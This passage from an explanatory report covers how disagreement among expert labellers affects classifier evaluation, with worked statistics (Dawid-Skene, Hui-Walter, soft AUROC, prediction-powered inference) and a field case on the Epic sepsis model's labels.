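| Missing information | No help | Help if they tell readers what to look up | Helps if the adjudicator has more information |
| Different thresholds | Average them | Reduce the differences | Settles the case |
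| Vague definitions | No help | Remove much of the problem | Helps if rulings go into the instructions |
| Different values | Measure the split | Choose a side | Chooses a side |

Adding readers helps correct slips because people seldom make the same slip on the same case. If three readers each make an independent mistake on 10% of cases, their majority is wrong on only 2.8%. In a borderline case, adding readers makes the label more stable but doesn't remove the disagreement. Suppose that 60% of all pathologists would call a biopsy atypia and 40% would not. The majority of a three-person panel will then say that it isn't atypia 35% of the time, and the majority of a 101-person panel only 2% of the time.

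Asking for extra readers only when the first one was unsure would have missed most of the disagreements in B-Path. The pathologists matched the panel on 79% of readings when they were confident and on 60% when they were not. But they were confident most of the time, so the unsure readings contained only about 30% of the disagreements.

*Atypical Ductal Hyperplasia at the Margin of Lumpectomy* summarises older studies of borderline breast lesions that support giving raters better instructions. In a study by Rosai, five pathologists never agreed unanimously on a lesion. Schnitt and colleagues gave six pathologists standard criteria and training beforehand, and all six agreed on 58% of the lesions. In a later study by Jain and colleagues, all nine pathologists agreed on 32%.

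The comparison between the last two studies is less impressive than it looks, because unanimity is harder to reach in a larger group. If every reader independently gave the usual answer 90% of the time, six readers would all agree on 53% of cases and nine on 39%. The lesions also differed between the studies. The increase from Rosai's result to Schnitt's is too big for group size to explain, but nobody gave the same slides to trained and untrained readers, so the size of the benefit from training is uncertain. A standard form is cheaper than training, and Allison and colleagues introduced one to prevent the coding mistakes they had found.

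Adjudication is easy to overrate because it always produces a label. The pathology panel reached a consensus on every case after review and discussion, but other groups have not. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* describes ten biopsies on which local specialists could not agree even after a group review. Thirteen members of a national committee then read the biopsies and held two online meetings. Cabitza and colleagues cite a study of Parkinson's disease in which assessors disagreed on more than half of the cases, and group discussion did not resolve all of the disagreements.

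A panel's consensus may also be wrong, and another panel might not reach the same one, because members may give way to the most senior or most stubborn person. Developers could test whether the verdicts are repeatable by sending a sample of the disputed cases to a second panel that doesn't know what the first decided. If the two panels often disagree, the adjudicated labels are less reliable than they appear.

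When information is missing, the most useful judge may be someone with less training. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which Patton and colleagues asked people to label images from Twitter. Members of the local community recognised signs of gang membership that trained social work students missed. Adding more students would probably not have helped.

### An adjudication procedure from 2026

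*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that evaluates language models, produces its reference labels. The paper's example is how models handle news and politics, including whether an answer is politically neutral.

- Senior experts explain in interviews how they judge real answers from language models. A small team turns their reasoning into written standards with examples.
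- Two other experts apply the standards independently, without seeing each other's labels.
- If the two disagree, a senior expert decides. If the same kind of disagreement keeps recurring, the company revises the standards.
- Some disputes remain because reasonable experts see the matter differently. A larger group then decides under the same guidelines, by majority vote if it can't reach agreement.

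The company aims for a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67 between the two experts. On about 160 test answers, they reached 0.72 for neutrality, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.83, so the true agreement could be below the target. For the direction of political lean, they reached 0.65, just below the target.

A standard can meet a target of this kind and still be wrong. Labeling every message that contains the word "kill" as a threat would be a terrible rule, but it would give an alpha of 1. Revising the standards until experts agree makes the labels more repeatable, but someone still has to check that the standards describe what the filter is meant to catch.

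Goldfarb and colleagues also compared automated judges with and without expert guidance. When spotting problematic news sources, the guided judge agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.79, while two coding agents that had to invent their own standards scored 0.03 and 0.30. Goldfarb and colleagues take this as evidence that expert reasoning is indispensable. A simpler explanation is that the experts' standard includes choices an outsider can't guess, such as counting all commercial content as problematic. The result shows that a model needs to be told the standard, but it doesn't show that the standard is right.

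### One class, or all the votes?

Careful readers may still disagree after a developer has removed accidental labeling errors, supplied the missing context and tightened the definitions. The dispute is about what to do with the remaining disagreement.

One argument for giving each message a single adjudicated class is that a filter must either raise an alarm or let the message through. The people affected also need to know which rule applied and who is responsible for it. A student's parents can appeal against a written standard with a named adjudicator, but a report that 63 of 104 raters found the message threatening gives them nothing to appeal against. Accountability is central to Goldfarb and colleagues' argument for independent experts, since a company that judges its own product isn't credible. They also argue that experts notice things other people miss. For example, a clinician reading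 medical advice checks whether it gets the urgency right, while a layperson may go by its tone, so counting their votes equally would discard the clinician's knowledge.

This argument is strongest where experts can learn from their mistakes. Goldfarb and colleagues cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is trustworthy when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has practiced for a long time with feedback. Content moderators often don't get that feedback. For example, someone who removes a threatening message seldom finds out whether the sender meant it.

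Cabitza and colleagues defend the opposite view, which they call perspectivism. A majority vote gives the same label to a message that 51% of readers consider a threat and to one that 99% do, so a classifier trained on the result can't learn which messages are contested. If a minority consistently sees a danger that others overlook, a majority vote removes its view from the labels every time. In hard cases, that minority may include the only people who understand the subject. Cabitza and colleagues also cite experiments, including one on hate speech by Akhtar, Basile and Patti, in which classifiers trained on the separate opinions made better predictions.

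Weak perspectivism collects many opinions but may combine them into one label at the end, while strong perspectivism keeps all the opinions through training and testing. The simplest way to keep them all is to include each training example once for every label it received, so that a message with seven "threat" votes and three "safe" votes appears ten times.

A perspectivist can answer the point about decisions by separating the label from the action. The classifier predicts how people would vote, and the school district sets a public rule for acting on the prediction, such as raising an alarm if at least 30% of any large group of students would feel threatened. The filter still produces a decision, and the district is still accountable. Parents can also see how much disagreement the district is willing to override, whereas an adjudicated label would show them only the verdict.

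Defenders of a single class can reply that someone still has to adjudicate, by choosing the 30% and deciding which groups count. Keeping every vote also keeps slips and guesses, which don't reflect a rater's perspective. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters and still acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences from rater error. A share of votes is also easy to misread as a probability of danger. If 40% of pathologists diagnose atypia, that doesn't mean the patient has a 40% chance of having it, let alone a 40% chance of cancer.

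Strong perspectivism is also expensive, because it needs many ratings for each message. DICES has 104 usable ratings for each conversation, but most datasets have three to five. If 30% of people would consider a message a threat, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of three randomly chosen raters will (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Such a small sample gives little information about the minority view on any one message, although a classifier can learn something about that view from many similar messages.

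The right way to handle disagreement among raters depends on whether the label has a factual answer. A biopsy either does or doesn't come from a woman who will develop cancer, and a drug either did or didn't cause a rash. Raters' votes are evidence about such facts, so it makes sense to look for better evidence and to give more weight to raters who have been right before. But whether a cheerful answer about a lynching tree is acceptable is a question about how people should treat one another. Calling an adjudicator's answer a gold standard hides the fact that it is a policy decision.

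In practice, the two sides are closer than their stated positions suggest. Cabitza and colleagues count a meeting that ends in a single verdict as weakly perspectivist if everyone involved could express their view, so parts of Forum AI's procedure might qualify. Goldfarb and colleagues concede that a single label can erase ambiguity that matters, and they plan to mark contested cases and test whether models recognise them. This requires keeping the original votes, which take up almost no storage space. Developers can then train on a single label per item now and score the classifier against soft labels later.

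## Measuring accuracy when no reference is certain

Pathology panels and safety experts disagree and make mistakes, but developers still have to test classifiers against their judgments. Errors in even a fairly good reference standard can make a good classifier look inaccurate.

### A 95% filter that scores 65%

Suppose a filter has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, while the reference standard has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Of 10,000 messages, 1,000 are threats. Assume also that the errors are independent among threats and among non-threats, so that within each group the filter is equally likely to err whether the reference is right or wrong.

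| True class and reference label | Messages | Filter flags |
|---|---|---|
| Threat, labelled "threat" | 900 | 855 |
| Safe, labelled "threat" | 450 | 22.5 |
| Threat, labelled "safe" | 100 | 95 |
| Safe, labelled "safe" | 8,550 | 427.5 |

The filter flags 877.5 of the 1,350 messages labeled "threat" in the reference, so its apparent sensitivity is 65%. Its apparent specificity is 94%, close to the true value, because nearly all the "safe" labels are right.

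In general, let t be the share of messages that are threats, S and C the filter's sensitivity and specificity, and s and c those of the reference. Then

apparent sensitivity = (tsS + (1 − t)(1 − c)(1 − C)) / (ts + (1 − t)(1 − c))

The formula is easier to read with r, the share of "threat" labels that are correct:

apparent sensitivity = rS + (1 − r)(1 − C)

Here r is two-thirds, so even a flawless filter would have an apparent sensitivity of only 67%. As threats get rarer, r falls. With the same filter and the same reference, the apparent sensitivity would be 90% if half of the messages were threats and 19% if 1% were. Two studies of the same filter could therefore report very different sensitivities just because threats were more common in one study's messages.

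As early as 1980, Hui and Walter pointed out in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that researchers had exaggerated the errors of computer diagnosis by treating a physician's diagnosis as correct.

Developers who know s and c can calculate S and C. The reference labels 13.5% of messages "threat", so 0.135 = 0.90t + 0.05(1 − t), which gives t = 10%. The apparent sensitivity and specificity then provide two equations for S and C. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, found seven correction methods that rely on knowing the reference's accuracy. A small error in s or c can change the results greatly. If the developers believed that the reference's specificity was 96% instead of 95%, they would calculate a sensitivity of 86% for the filter, and if they believed it was 94%, they would get an impossible 106%.

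### Shared errors flatter the classifier

Independence is a reasonable assumption if the two tests work by different mechanisms, according to *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*. A filter trained and tested on human labels rarely meets this condition, because it learns some of the labellers' mistakes.

In the extreme case, the filter's 450 false alarms are the same 450 safe messages that the reference labels "threat", and the 50 threats it misses are among the 100 that the reference misses. The filter then flags all 1,350 messages labelled "threat" and clears 8,600 of the 8,650 labelled "safe". It appears to have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99.4%, although both are really 95%. If the errors overlap only partly, the apparent sensitivity can be between 65% and 100%.

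Even a moderate overlap between two tests' errors can inflate the apparent sensitivity of a new test, as an example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* shows. The reference test finds half of all infections and never raises a false alarm, and the new test finds 80% of infections. If their errors are independent, both tests catch 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of infected people. The new test's sensitivity, measured against the reference, is then 0.40/0.50, or 80%, which is correct. If the two results instead have a correlation of 0.4 among infected people, perhaps because both tests tend to miss mild infections, the share that both catch rises by 0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.08, to 48%. The apparent sensitivity becomes 0.48/0.50, or 96%, although the true figure is still 80%.

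A low score against an imperfect reference may therefore be too pessimistic, and a high one too optimistic. The score alone doesn't reveal which.

### Estimating the labellers and the classes together

If several people label the same messages, their pattern of agreement can be used to estimate how accurate each of them is. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) used this to estimate error rates in patient records when nobody knew the true answers. The model treats the true class as unobserved. It has a number for each class, giving how common that class is, and a confusion table for each labeller, which is a transition matrix for that person alone.

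Suppose labellers A, B and C read the same 1,000 messages. The invented results below show the probability that a message is a threat at different stages of the procedure.

| Who answered "threat" | Messages | Majority vote | After one round | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 35 | threat | 99% | 99% |
| A and one other | 48 | threat | 82% | 93% |
| B and C only | 37 | threat | 51% | 3% |
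| A only | 21 | safe | 18% | 69% |
| B only or C only | 288 | safe | 5% | 0.4% |
| Nobody | 571 | safe | 0.2% | 0.1% |

1. Start with a guess at the true classes, such as the majority vote. Here it gives 120 threats.
2. Treat the guess as the truth and fill in each labeller's confusion table by counting. A called 83 of the 120 threats "threat", or 69%. B and C each managed 96, or 80%. Among the 880 messages presumed safe, A raised false alarms on 2.4%, and B and C on 16.4% each.
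3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each class for each message. For a message that only B and C called a threat, multiply the share of threats by the probability of these three answers to a threat: 0.12 × 0.31 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.024. The same calculation for a safe message gives 0.88 × 0.976 × 0.164 × 0.164 = 0.023. The message now has about a 51% chance of being a threat.
4. Fill in the tables again, counting each message in proportion to its probabilities, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

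Dawid and Skene call this procedure "slow but sure". In this example, its final estimates are that A catches 97% of threats and raises false alarms on 1% of safe messages, while B and C each catch 61% and raise false alarms on 20%. The majority vote had made A look like the worst at catching threats because B and C could outvote A when both were wrong.

A and B both answered "threat" to 59 messages, far more than the roughly 25 expected by chance. B and C both did so for 72, only a little more than the 58 expected by chance. The simplest explanation for these counts is that A's answers usually match the true class, and B's and C's do so much less reliably.

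Wilson, Williams and colleagues, including Skene, applied this kind of estimate to doctors in *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (1980). They had ten anaesthetists judge from limited data whether 200 patients were fit for surgery. They then estimated each patient's "true" fitness and placed each anaesthetist on a scale from optimism to pessimism. The same approach can test a classifier or a single expert. Su describes how Smyth and colleagues tested scientists who were looking for volcanoes in radar images of Venus, where nobody could check the answers on the ground. To test one scientist, they estimated the correct labels from the answers of all the others. Leaving out that scientist's own answers is important because anyone who helps to set the reference will tend to agree with it.

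Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) point out in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that with few labels, the procedure often estimates error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. But a rater who labels five threats correctly can still mislabel others. Their software avoids these extreme estimates by using a weak prior, roughly equivalent to eight imagined ratings per class, 60% of them correct.

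More data doesn't help if labellers make the same mistakes. The basic model assumes that their answers are independent given the true class. If B copied C, the best-fitting solution would treat their shared answer as the truth, rate both as perfectly accurate, and count A's disagreements as errors. If no labeller knows that "a long nap" means a beating, the model will confidently classify those messages as safe. And if a message has no true class, the model will still assign it the class that best accounts for the votes.

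### Two tests in two populations

Two tests on one group of people don't provide enough information for this procedure. Each person has one of four combinations of results, and the shares of people with each combination must add up to 1, so the data provide only three independent numbers. The procedure has to estimate five: a false positive rate and a false negative rate for each test, and the share of people who are ill.

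Hui and Walter solved this by adding a second population in which a different share of people are ill. If the tests have the same error rates in both populations, the second adds three free quantities but only one unknown, its own share of ill people, which brings the total to six of each. (Three labellers and one population give seven of each, which is why the example with A, B and C had a solution.) The method fails if the disease is equally common in both populations, and its estimates become unstable if the shares are close.

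They compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. In an American school district, both tests were positive for 14 of 555 people, both were negative for 528, and they disagreed for 13. In a sanatorium, the corresponding numbers were 887, 367 and 68 out of 1,322. The six estimates were:

| | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Mantoux test | 0.7% | 3.4% |
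| Tine test | 1.6% | 3.1% |

| | Share with tuberculosis |
|---|---|
| School district | 2.7% |
| Sanatorium | 71.7% |

As with the neighbour method, a second solution with the classes swapped fits equally well. Hui and Walter ruled it out by assuming the standard test is better than guessing.

They write that independent errors are plausible when two tests have unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Independence is less convincing in their own example of two skin tests, since someone whose skin doesn't react could test negative on both. They could partly check it on 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed. The false negative rates in this group were 3.0% for Mantoux and 3.3% for Tine, close to the estimates. If the tests had shared many of their misses, the estimates should have been clearly lower than these rates. The check didn't cover false positives,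 and the patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data.

Shared errors can make the method's estimates badly wrong without any sign of it in the data. For example, two filters might never raise false alarms but both miss the same 20% of threats, the veiled ones. If 50% of the sampled messages at one school and 10% at another are threats, both filters flag 40% of the messages at the first school and 8% at the second, and they never disagree. Hui and Walter's equations then give both filters a sensitivity and specificity of 100%, and put the shares of threats at 40% and 8%. These estimates fit the data perfectly because six unknowns can usually match six quantities whether or not the assumptions hold.

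A model that includes this dependence has more unknowns than the data can determine. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* discusses a screening test for bowel cancer that patients take twice, followed by a reference test. The three results can combine in eight ways, so the data provide seven independent proportions. A full model would have 13 unknowns: the share of patients with cancer, six error rates, and two measures of dependence for each of the three pairs of tests. To reduce the number, the review assumes that the screening test is equally accurate both times, that its errors are independent of the reference test's, and that a recorded cancer diagnosis is never false. The test results cannot confirm these assumptions, which are medical judgements.

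The assumption of equal error rates may fail just as easily in moderation. A developer could use two school districts as the two populations, but if students in one use more slang, both the filter and the labellers will probably miss more threats there.

### Scoring against soft labels

The methods so far assume that each example has a true class. When experts disagree, a developer can instead keep their votes as a soft label, which gives each class a probability. If six of ten experts call a message a threat, its label gives the threat class a probability of 0.6.

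Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, adapted a common measure called AUROC to such labels. With ordinary labels, AUROC is the share of all pairs of one threat and one safe message in which the threat has the higher score. With soft labels, any two messages can form such a pair to some degree. If message j has a higher score than message i, the pair earns credit equal to the probability that j is a threat and i is safe:

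soft AUROC = sum of p(j) × (1 − p(i)) over all pairs with j ranked above i, divided by (sum of all p) × (sum of all 1 − p)

For example, three messages might have soft labels of 1, 0.6 and 0. A filter that ranks them in that order earns credits of 0.4, 1 and 0.6 for the three pairs, so its score is 2.0/(1.6 × 1.4) = 0.89. A filter that ranks the disputed message above the certain threat scores 1.6/2.24 = 0.71. A majority vote would turn the labels into 1, 1 and 0, so both filters would have a perfect AUROC.

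Lionetti and colleagues compared four image-recognition networks on nine tasks involving skin lesions and chest X-rays. Soft scores were generally lower than ordinary ones and often put a different network first. For instance, the older network VGG-16 ranked first on several chest X-ray tasks. These changes in rank are more informative than the lower scores, which don't in themselves indicate worse performance, since even the ideal ranking in the example above reaches only 0.89. Among the programs for finding wrong labels in *CleanPatrick*, the skin photograph benchmark described earlier, one fell from second place to near the bottom with soft scores, while SelfClean stayed first.

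They also redrew the annotations at random to see how much the rankings depended on which votes happened to be in the data. Rankings based on soft labels were more stable, which is an advantage, but a stable ranking can still be wrong, and nobody has yet shown that choosing classifiers this way leads to better care.

### How much to trust six dermatologists

A soft label from a handful of experts is itself uncertain, because other experts might have voted differently. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) took this into account for a classifier that chooses among 419 skin conditions. Dermatologists gave ranked lists of possible diagnoses. The usual procedure gives a condition one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third, then treats the condition with the most points as the truth.

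This can hide a classifier's failure to suggest a dangerous condition. For one photograph, five of six dermatologists listed hemangioma, melanoma or both. A hemangioma is a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, while melanoma is a dangerous cancer. Hemangioma scores highest when the dermatologists' answers are combined, so a classifier whose three suggestions include hemangioma but not melanoma would get full marks.

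Stutz and colleagues replaced the single answer with 1,000 randomly drawn sets of probabilities for the conditions, based on the lists. They scored the classifier against the most probable condition in each set and averaged the results. The classifier that omitted melanoma scored 70% or 52% on this photograph, depending on the statistical model, and one that suggested both conditions scored 100% or 99%.

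The spread of the draws depends on how much the evaluator trusts the experts. In one of the models, the evaluator sets this trust by choosing the size of an imaginary poll whose votes split in the same proportions as the experts' opinions. If the experts split four to two between two diagnoses, the majority diagnosis leads in 75% of the draws with a poll of 3 voters, 81% with 6 and 97% with 30. A classifier that gives the majority diagnosis would earn 0.75, 0.81 or 0.97 of a point, respectively. Treating the observed shares as the truth amounts to unlimited trust. Stutz and colleagues say that the right level of trust is generally unclear, so they report results for a range of levels.

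At a medium level of trust, the leading condition was significantly uncertain for at least a quarter of the cases. One classifier's accuracy differed by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable draws, which is enough to reverse many published comparisons. The usual procedure typically overestimated accuracy. When the classifiers also had to name the second and third most likely conditions, their scores fell sharply and the classifiers' ranking changed. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty but left many cases unclear.

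Ignoring disagreement can also break the guarantee of a classifier that lists plausible answers, like the digit classifier described earlier. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz et al., 2023) reports that lists calibrated on voted labels to cover 72% of expert annotations fell short of that target by 10% on average.

### Comparing machines with experts on disputed cases

Averaging scores over clear and disputed cases can make a weak model look as good as an expert. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a biased coin. If 60% of experts give the majority answer to each question, another expert from the same group should match it about 60% of the time, and has about a 16 in a million chance of matching it on 80 or more of 100 questions. Someone who guesses between two answers will match it 50% of the time,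 so an expert and a guesser get similar scores.

They tested this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists and several AI models then took the same test. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the accuracy of the radiologists and of two models from late 2025 was:

| Radiologists giving the majority label | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
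|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| All | 500 | 93% | 72% | 72% |

The models nearly matched the radiologists on the most disputed X-rays but scored 26 points lower on the undisputed ones. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement whenever even experts score poorly. This requires several labels per case and a count of the cases at each level.

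However, splitting the data can leave very little in each group. For an enlarged heart, Gemini 3's overall F1 score was 0.66 and the radiologists' was 0.68, but on undisputed X-rays the scores were 0.35 and 0.70. Only about six of the 162 undisputed X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so a few mistakes could account for much of the gap. Accuracy on the undisputed X-rays was 91% for Gemini 3 and 98% for the radiologists.

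A classifier could also exceed the 60%. If experts err independently, their majority is right more often than any one of them, and a classifier that has learned what they have in common could match the majority more often than individual experts do. Elangovan and colleagues suspect that soft labels can't separate experts from guessers on disputed cases either, but their mathematics covers only majority labels. Whichever measure developers use, they should report a filter's performance on clear threats separately from its performance on messages that nobody can agree on.

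### Why reviewing only the disagreements misleads

When a classifier and the reference disagree, one option is to ask another expert which was right and correct the reference if it was wrong. Medical researchers call this discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that it is typically not recommended because the results are biased.

In the opening example, the filter and the reference disagree on 995 of the 10,000 messages if their errors are independent. Suppose a perfect judge settles all of these disagreements. The judge never reviews the 22.5 safe messages that the filter and the reference both labeled as threats, or the 5 threats that they both labeled as safe, so these errors count as successes for the filter. Its measured sensitivity becomes 95.6% and its specificity 95.2%. These estimates are much better than before and only slightly too high.

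The result is much worse when the filter and the reference share errors. In the extreme case described above, they disagree on only 50 messages, all threats that the filter caught and the reference missed. After the judge corrects these, the filter has a perfect score on both measures, although it is still wrong about 500 messages. The review can only correct reference mistakes that count against the filter, so the more mistakes the two share, the more of the filter's errors go undetected.

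*Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, found the same pattern in a small simulation. The simulated language model caught 77% of relevant documents, but it appeared to catch 63% when compared with imperfect human labels and 79% after reviewers who knew the correct labels settled the disagreements. The exact figures mean little because they come from one run with 100 documents, but the direction follows from the arithmetic.

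Test makers still report such improvements. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* describes further testing of 62 results on which a new test and its comparators disagreed. Although 34 of the disagreements remained unresolved, the new test's agreement on positive samples rose to 95.3%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* does better by reporting what further tests found about the disagreements while leaving the original performance figures unchanged.

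As with flagged labels, the solution is to also check a random sample of the rest, which here means the messages on which the filter and the reference agree. The sample may have to be large. In the opening example with independent errors, only 5 of the roughly 8,100 messages that both labeled safe are threats.

### A few trusted labels and many cheap ones

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a guard model is wrong on 20,500 difficult prompts. Experts can check only 500 of its decisions, chosen at random, but another language model can check them all. The language model's verdicts alone would give a precise estimate of the error rate, but probably a biased one. Using only the experts' verdicts would avoid that bias, but the estimate would be imprecise because it would rest on just 500 decisions.

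Prediction-powered inference combines the two. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the average of the cheap verdicts on the large set and subtract the average error of those verdicts on the small set:

estimate = (average cheap verdict on the large set) − (average of cheap verdict minus trusted verdict on the small set)

Let a verdict be 1 if the guard model was wrong and 0 if it was right. Suppose the experts find 150 wrong decisions among the 500, the language model finds 175, and 140 are on both lists. The language model's average error is then (175 − 150)/500, or 5 percentage points. If the language model labels 36% of the other 20,000 decisions as wrong, the corrected estimate of the guard model's error rate is 36% − 5% = 31%.

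The 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(V₁/500 + V₂/20,000)

V₁ is the variance of the difference between the language model's and the experts' verdicts, here 0.0875, and V₂ is the variance of the language model's verdicts, 0.23. The interval is therefore 31% ± 2.7 points. The experts' verdicts alone would give 30% ± 4.0 points, and narrowing that to ± 2.7 points would take more than 1,100 expert verdicts instead of 500. The language model's verdicts alone would give 36% ± 0.7 points, a narrower interval but around the wrong number. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who make the same mistake in planning, by counting predictions as gold-standard labels, will collect too few real ones.

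The guarantee requires no assumption about how good the language model is, but a poor model can make the estimate less precise than the experts' verdicts alone. This happens easily with rare classes. Suppose that experts find 60 threats in 1,000 messages and the language model finds 120, of which 55 are correct. The variance of the difference between their verdicts is 0.066, larger than the 0.056 for the experts' verdicts alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains a later version of the method that solves this by multiplying the language model's verdicts by a factor λ in both parts of the formula. With λ = 0 it ignores those verdicts, and with λ = 1 it is the original method. In this example, λ = 0.45 reduces the variance to 0.035. With enough verdicts from the language model, the experts then need to label only about 60% as many messages as they would without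 it to get the same precision.

When λ is chosen from the data and there are many trusted labels, the estimate is never less precise than one that ignores the cheap labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proved that this fails in small samples. For normally distributed data, the correlation between cheap and trusted labels must be at least 1/√(n − 2) to improve precision at all, where n is the number of trusted labels. This minimum is 0.33 with 11 trusted labels and 0.10 with 102. Labels from most useful language models should easily meet it, so the main obstacle with rare threats is still that a random sample contains too few of them.

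The method also assumes the trusted labels are correct. If the experts and the language model both miss veiled threats, the correction term won't include those errors, and the confidence interval will overstate the filter's accuracy no matter how many messages the language model reads.

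## What systems in use reveal

The experiments that deliberately corrupt labels change one thing at a time. When a classifier fails in use, the hospital, the patients and the definition of the class may all differ from those in the developers' test, so the cause is harder to identify. Field evidence is still useful because it shows which defects developers miss.

### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

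Sepsis is a severe, organ-damaging reaction to infection. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are vague. More than half of American hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems. In 2018, the company released a model that repeatedly scores every patient's risk of sepsis.

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model in 2021, using data on 27,697 patients over ten months, according to NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung institute. Epic had reported an AUROC of 76% to 83%, where guessing would score 50%. The Michigan team found 63%, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It also missed two-thirds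 of the patients who had sepsis, writes Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In 1,000 hospital stays, that comes to roughly 190 alerts, of which 23 are correct, and 46 patients with sepsis who get no alert.

Singh traced the gap to Epic's labels. Epic had counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, but hospitals bill differently and billing codes are a poor guide to who was ill. Epic had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. If a patient meets the clinical criteria at noon, the software raises an alert at 5 p.m. and a doctor orders antibiotics at 6 p.m., Epic's definition treats the alert as an hour early even though it came five hours after the patient met the criteria. If doctors never recognise a case, the hospital probably won't bill for it, and a correct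 alert counts as a false alarm.

Epic disputed the study. Singh described the dispute as one about definitions and didn't accuse the company of a miscalculation. But the two tests also used different hospitals and patients, so the definition may not explain the whole gap. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and patients had more illnesses. Outside tests of the model produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The 0.83 came from a study that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes, a label much like Epic's own.

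A later Michigan study gives better evidence about timing, because the researchers took the scores the model had already given to 77,000 adults at one hospital and changed only which scores they counted. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports an AUROC of 87% using scores from the whole stay, 62% using only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% using only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

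The researchers suspect that the model was detecting the doctors' suspicions. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors give once they suspect an infection. This is probably much of the explanation, but the study can't separate it from another one. Patients are usually less ill before the culture than after it, so even a model that used only heart rate and temperature would do worse on the earlier scores.

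### When the order predicts more than the result

Hospital records contain many such traces of what doctors think. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to measure how well these traces predict survival three years later. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, whether someone had ordered the test was significantly associated with survival, regardless of the test's result. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, they were less likely to die, mostly because the tests were part of routine check-ups, such as those for cholesterol.

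An abnormal white blood cell count can be a sign of infection or cancer, but patients with a normal count at 4 a.m. had a lower survival rate (85.4%) than patients tested at 4 p.m. whose count was too low (93.0%) or too high (91.4%). Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried. The time since the previous test matters even more. Patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test had a survival rate of 78.9%, while those with an abnormal count after at least a year had rates above 95%.

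Agniel and colleagues then compared how well each test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing included the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test. For 174 tests, either the result or the timing improved on predictions from age, sex and race alone, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them. Each model used only one kind of test, so the comparison doesn't show that timing would beat results in a model that combined hundreds of them. The records date from 2001 to 2006, and ordering habits have changed since.

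A missingness indicator captures the same kind of information. That information is legitimate for predicting survival, but it is nearly useless for an early warning, because a prediction based on the doctor's own worry gives the doctor no new information. Accuracy on past records doesn't show whether a model is useful for early warning or only for predicting survival.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that hospitals adjust to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When they counted only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis),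 the range fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. So the new version seems to depend much less on the doctors' suspicions.

Most alerts are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could catch a very different share of cases.

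The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available, because the model is unreliable that early without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of cases there instead of 60%.

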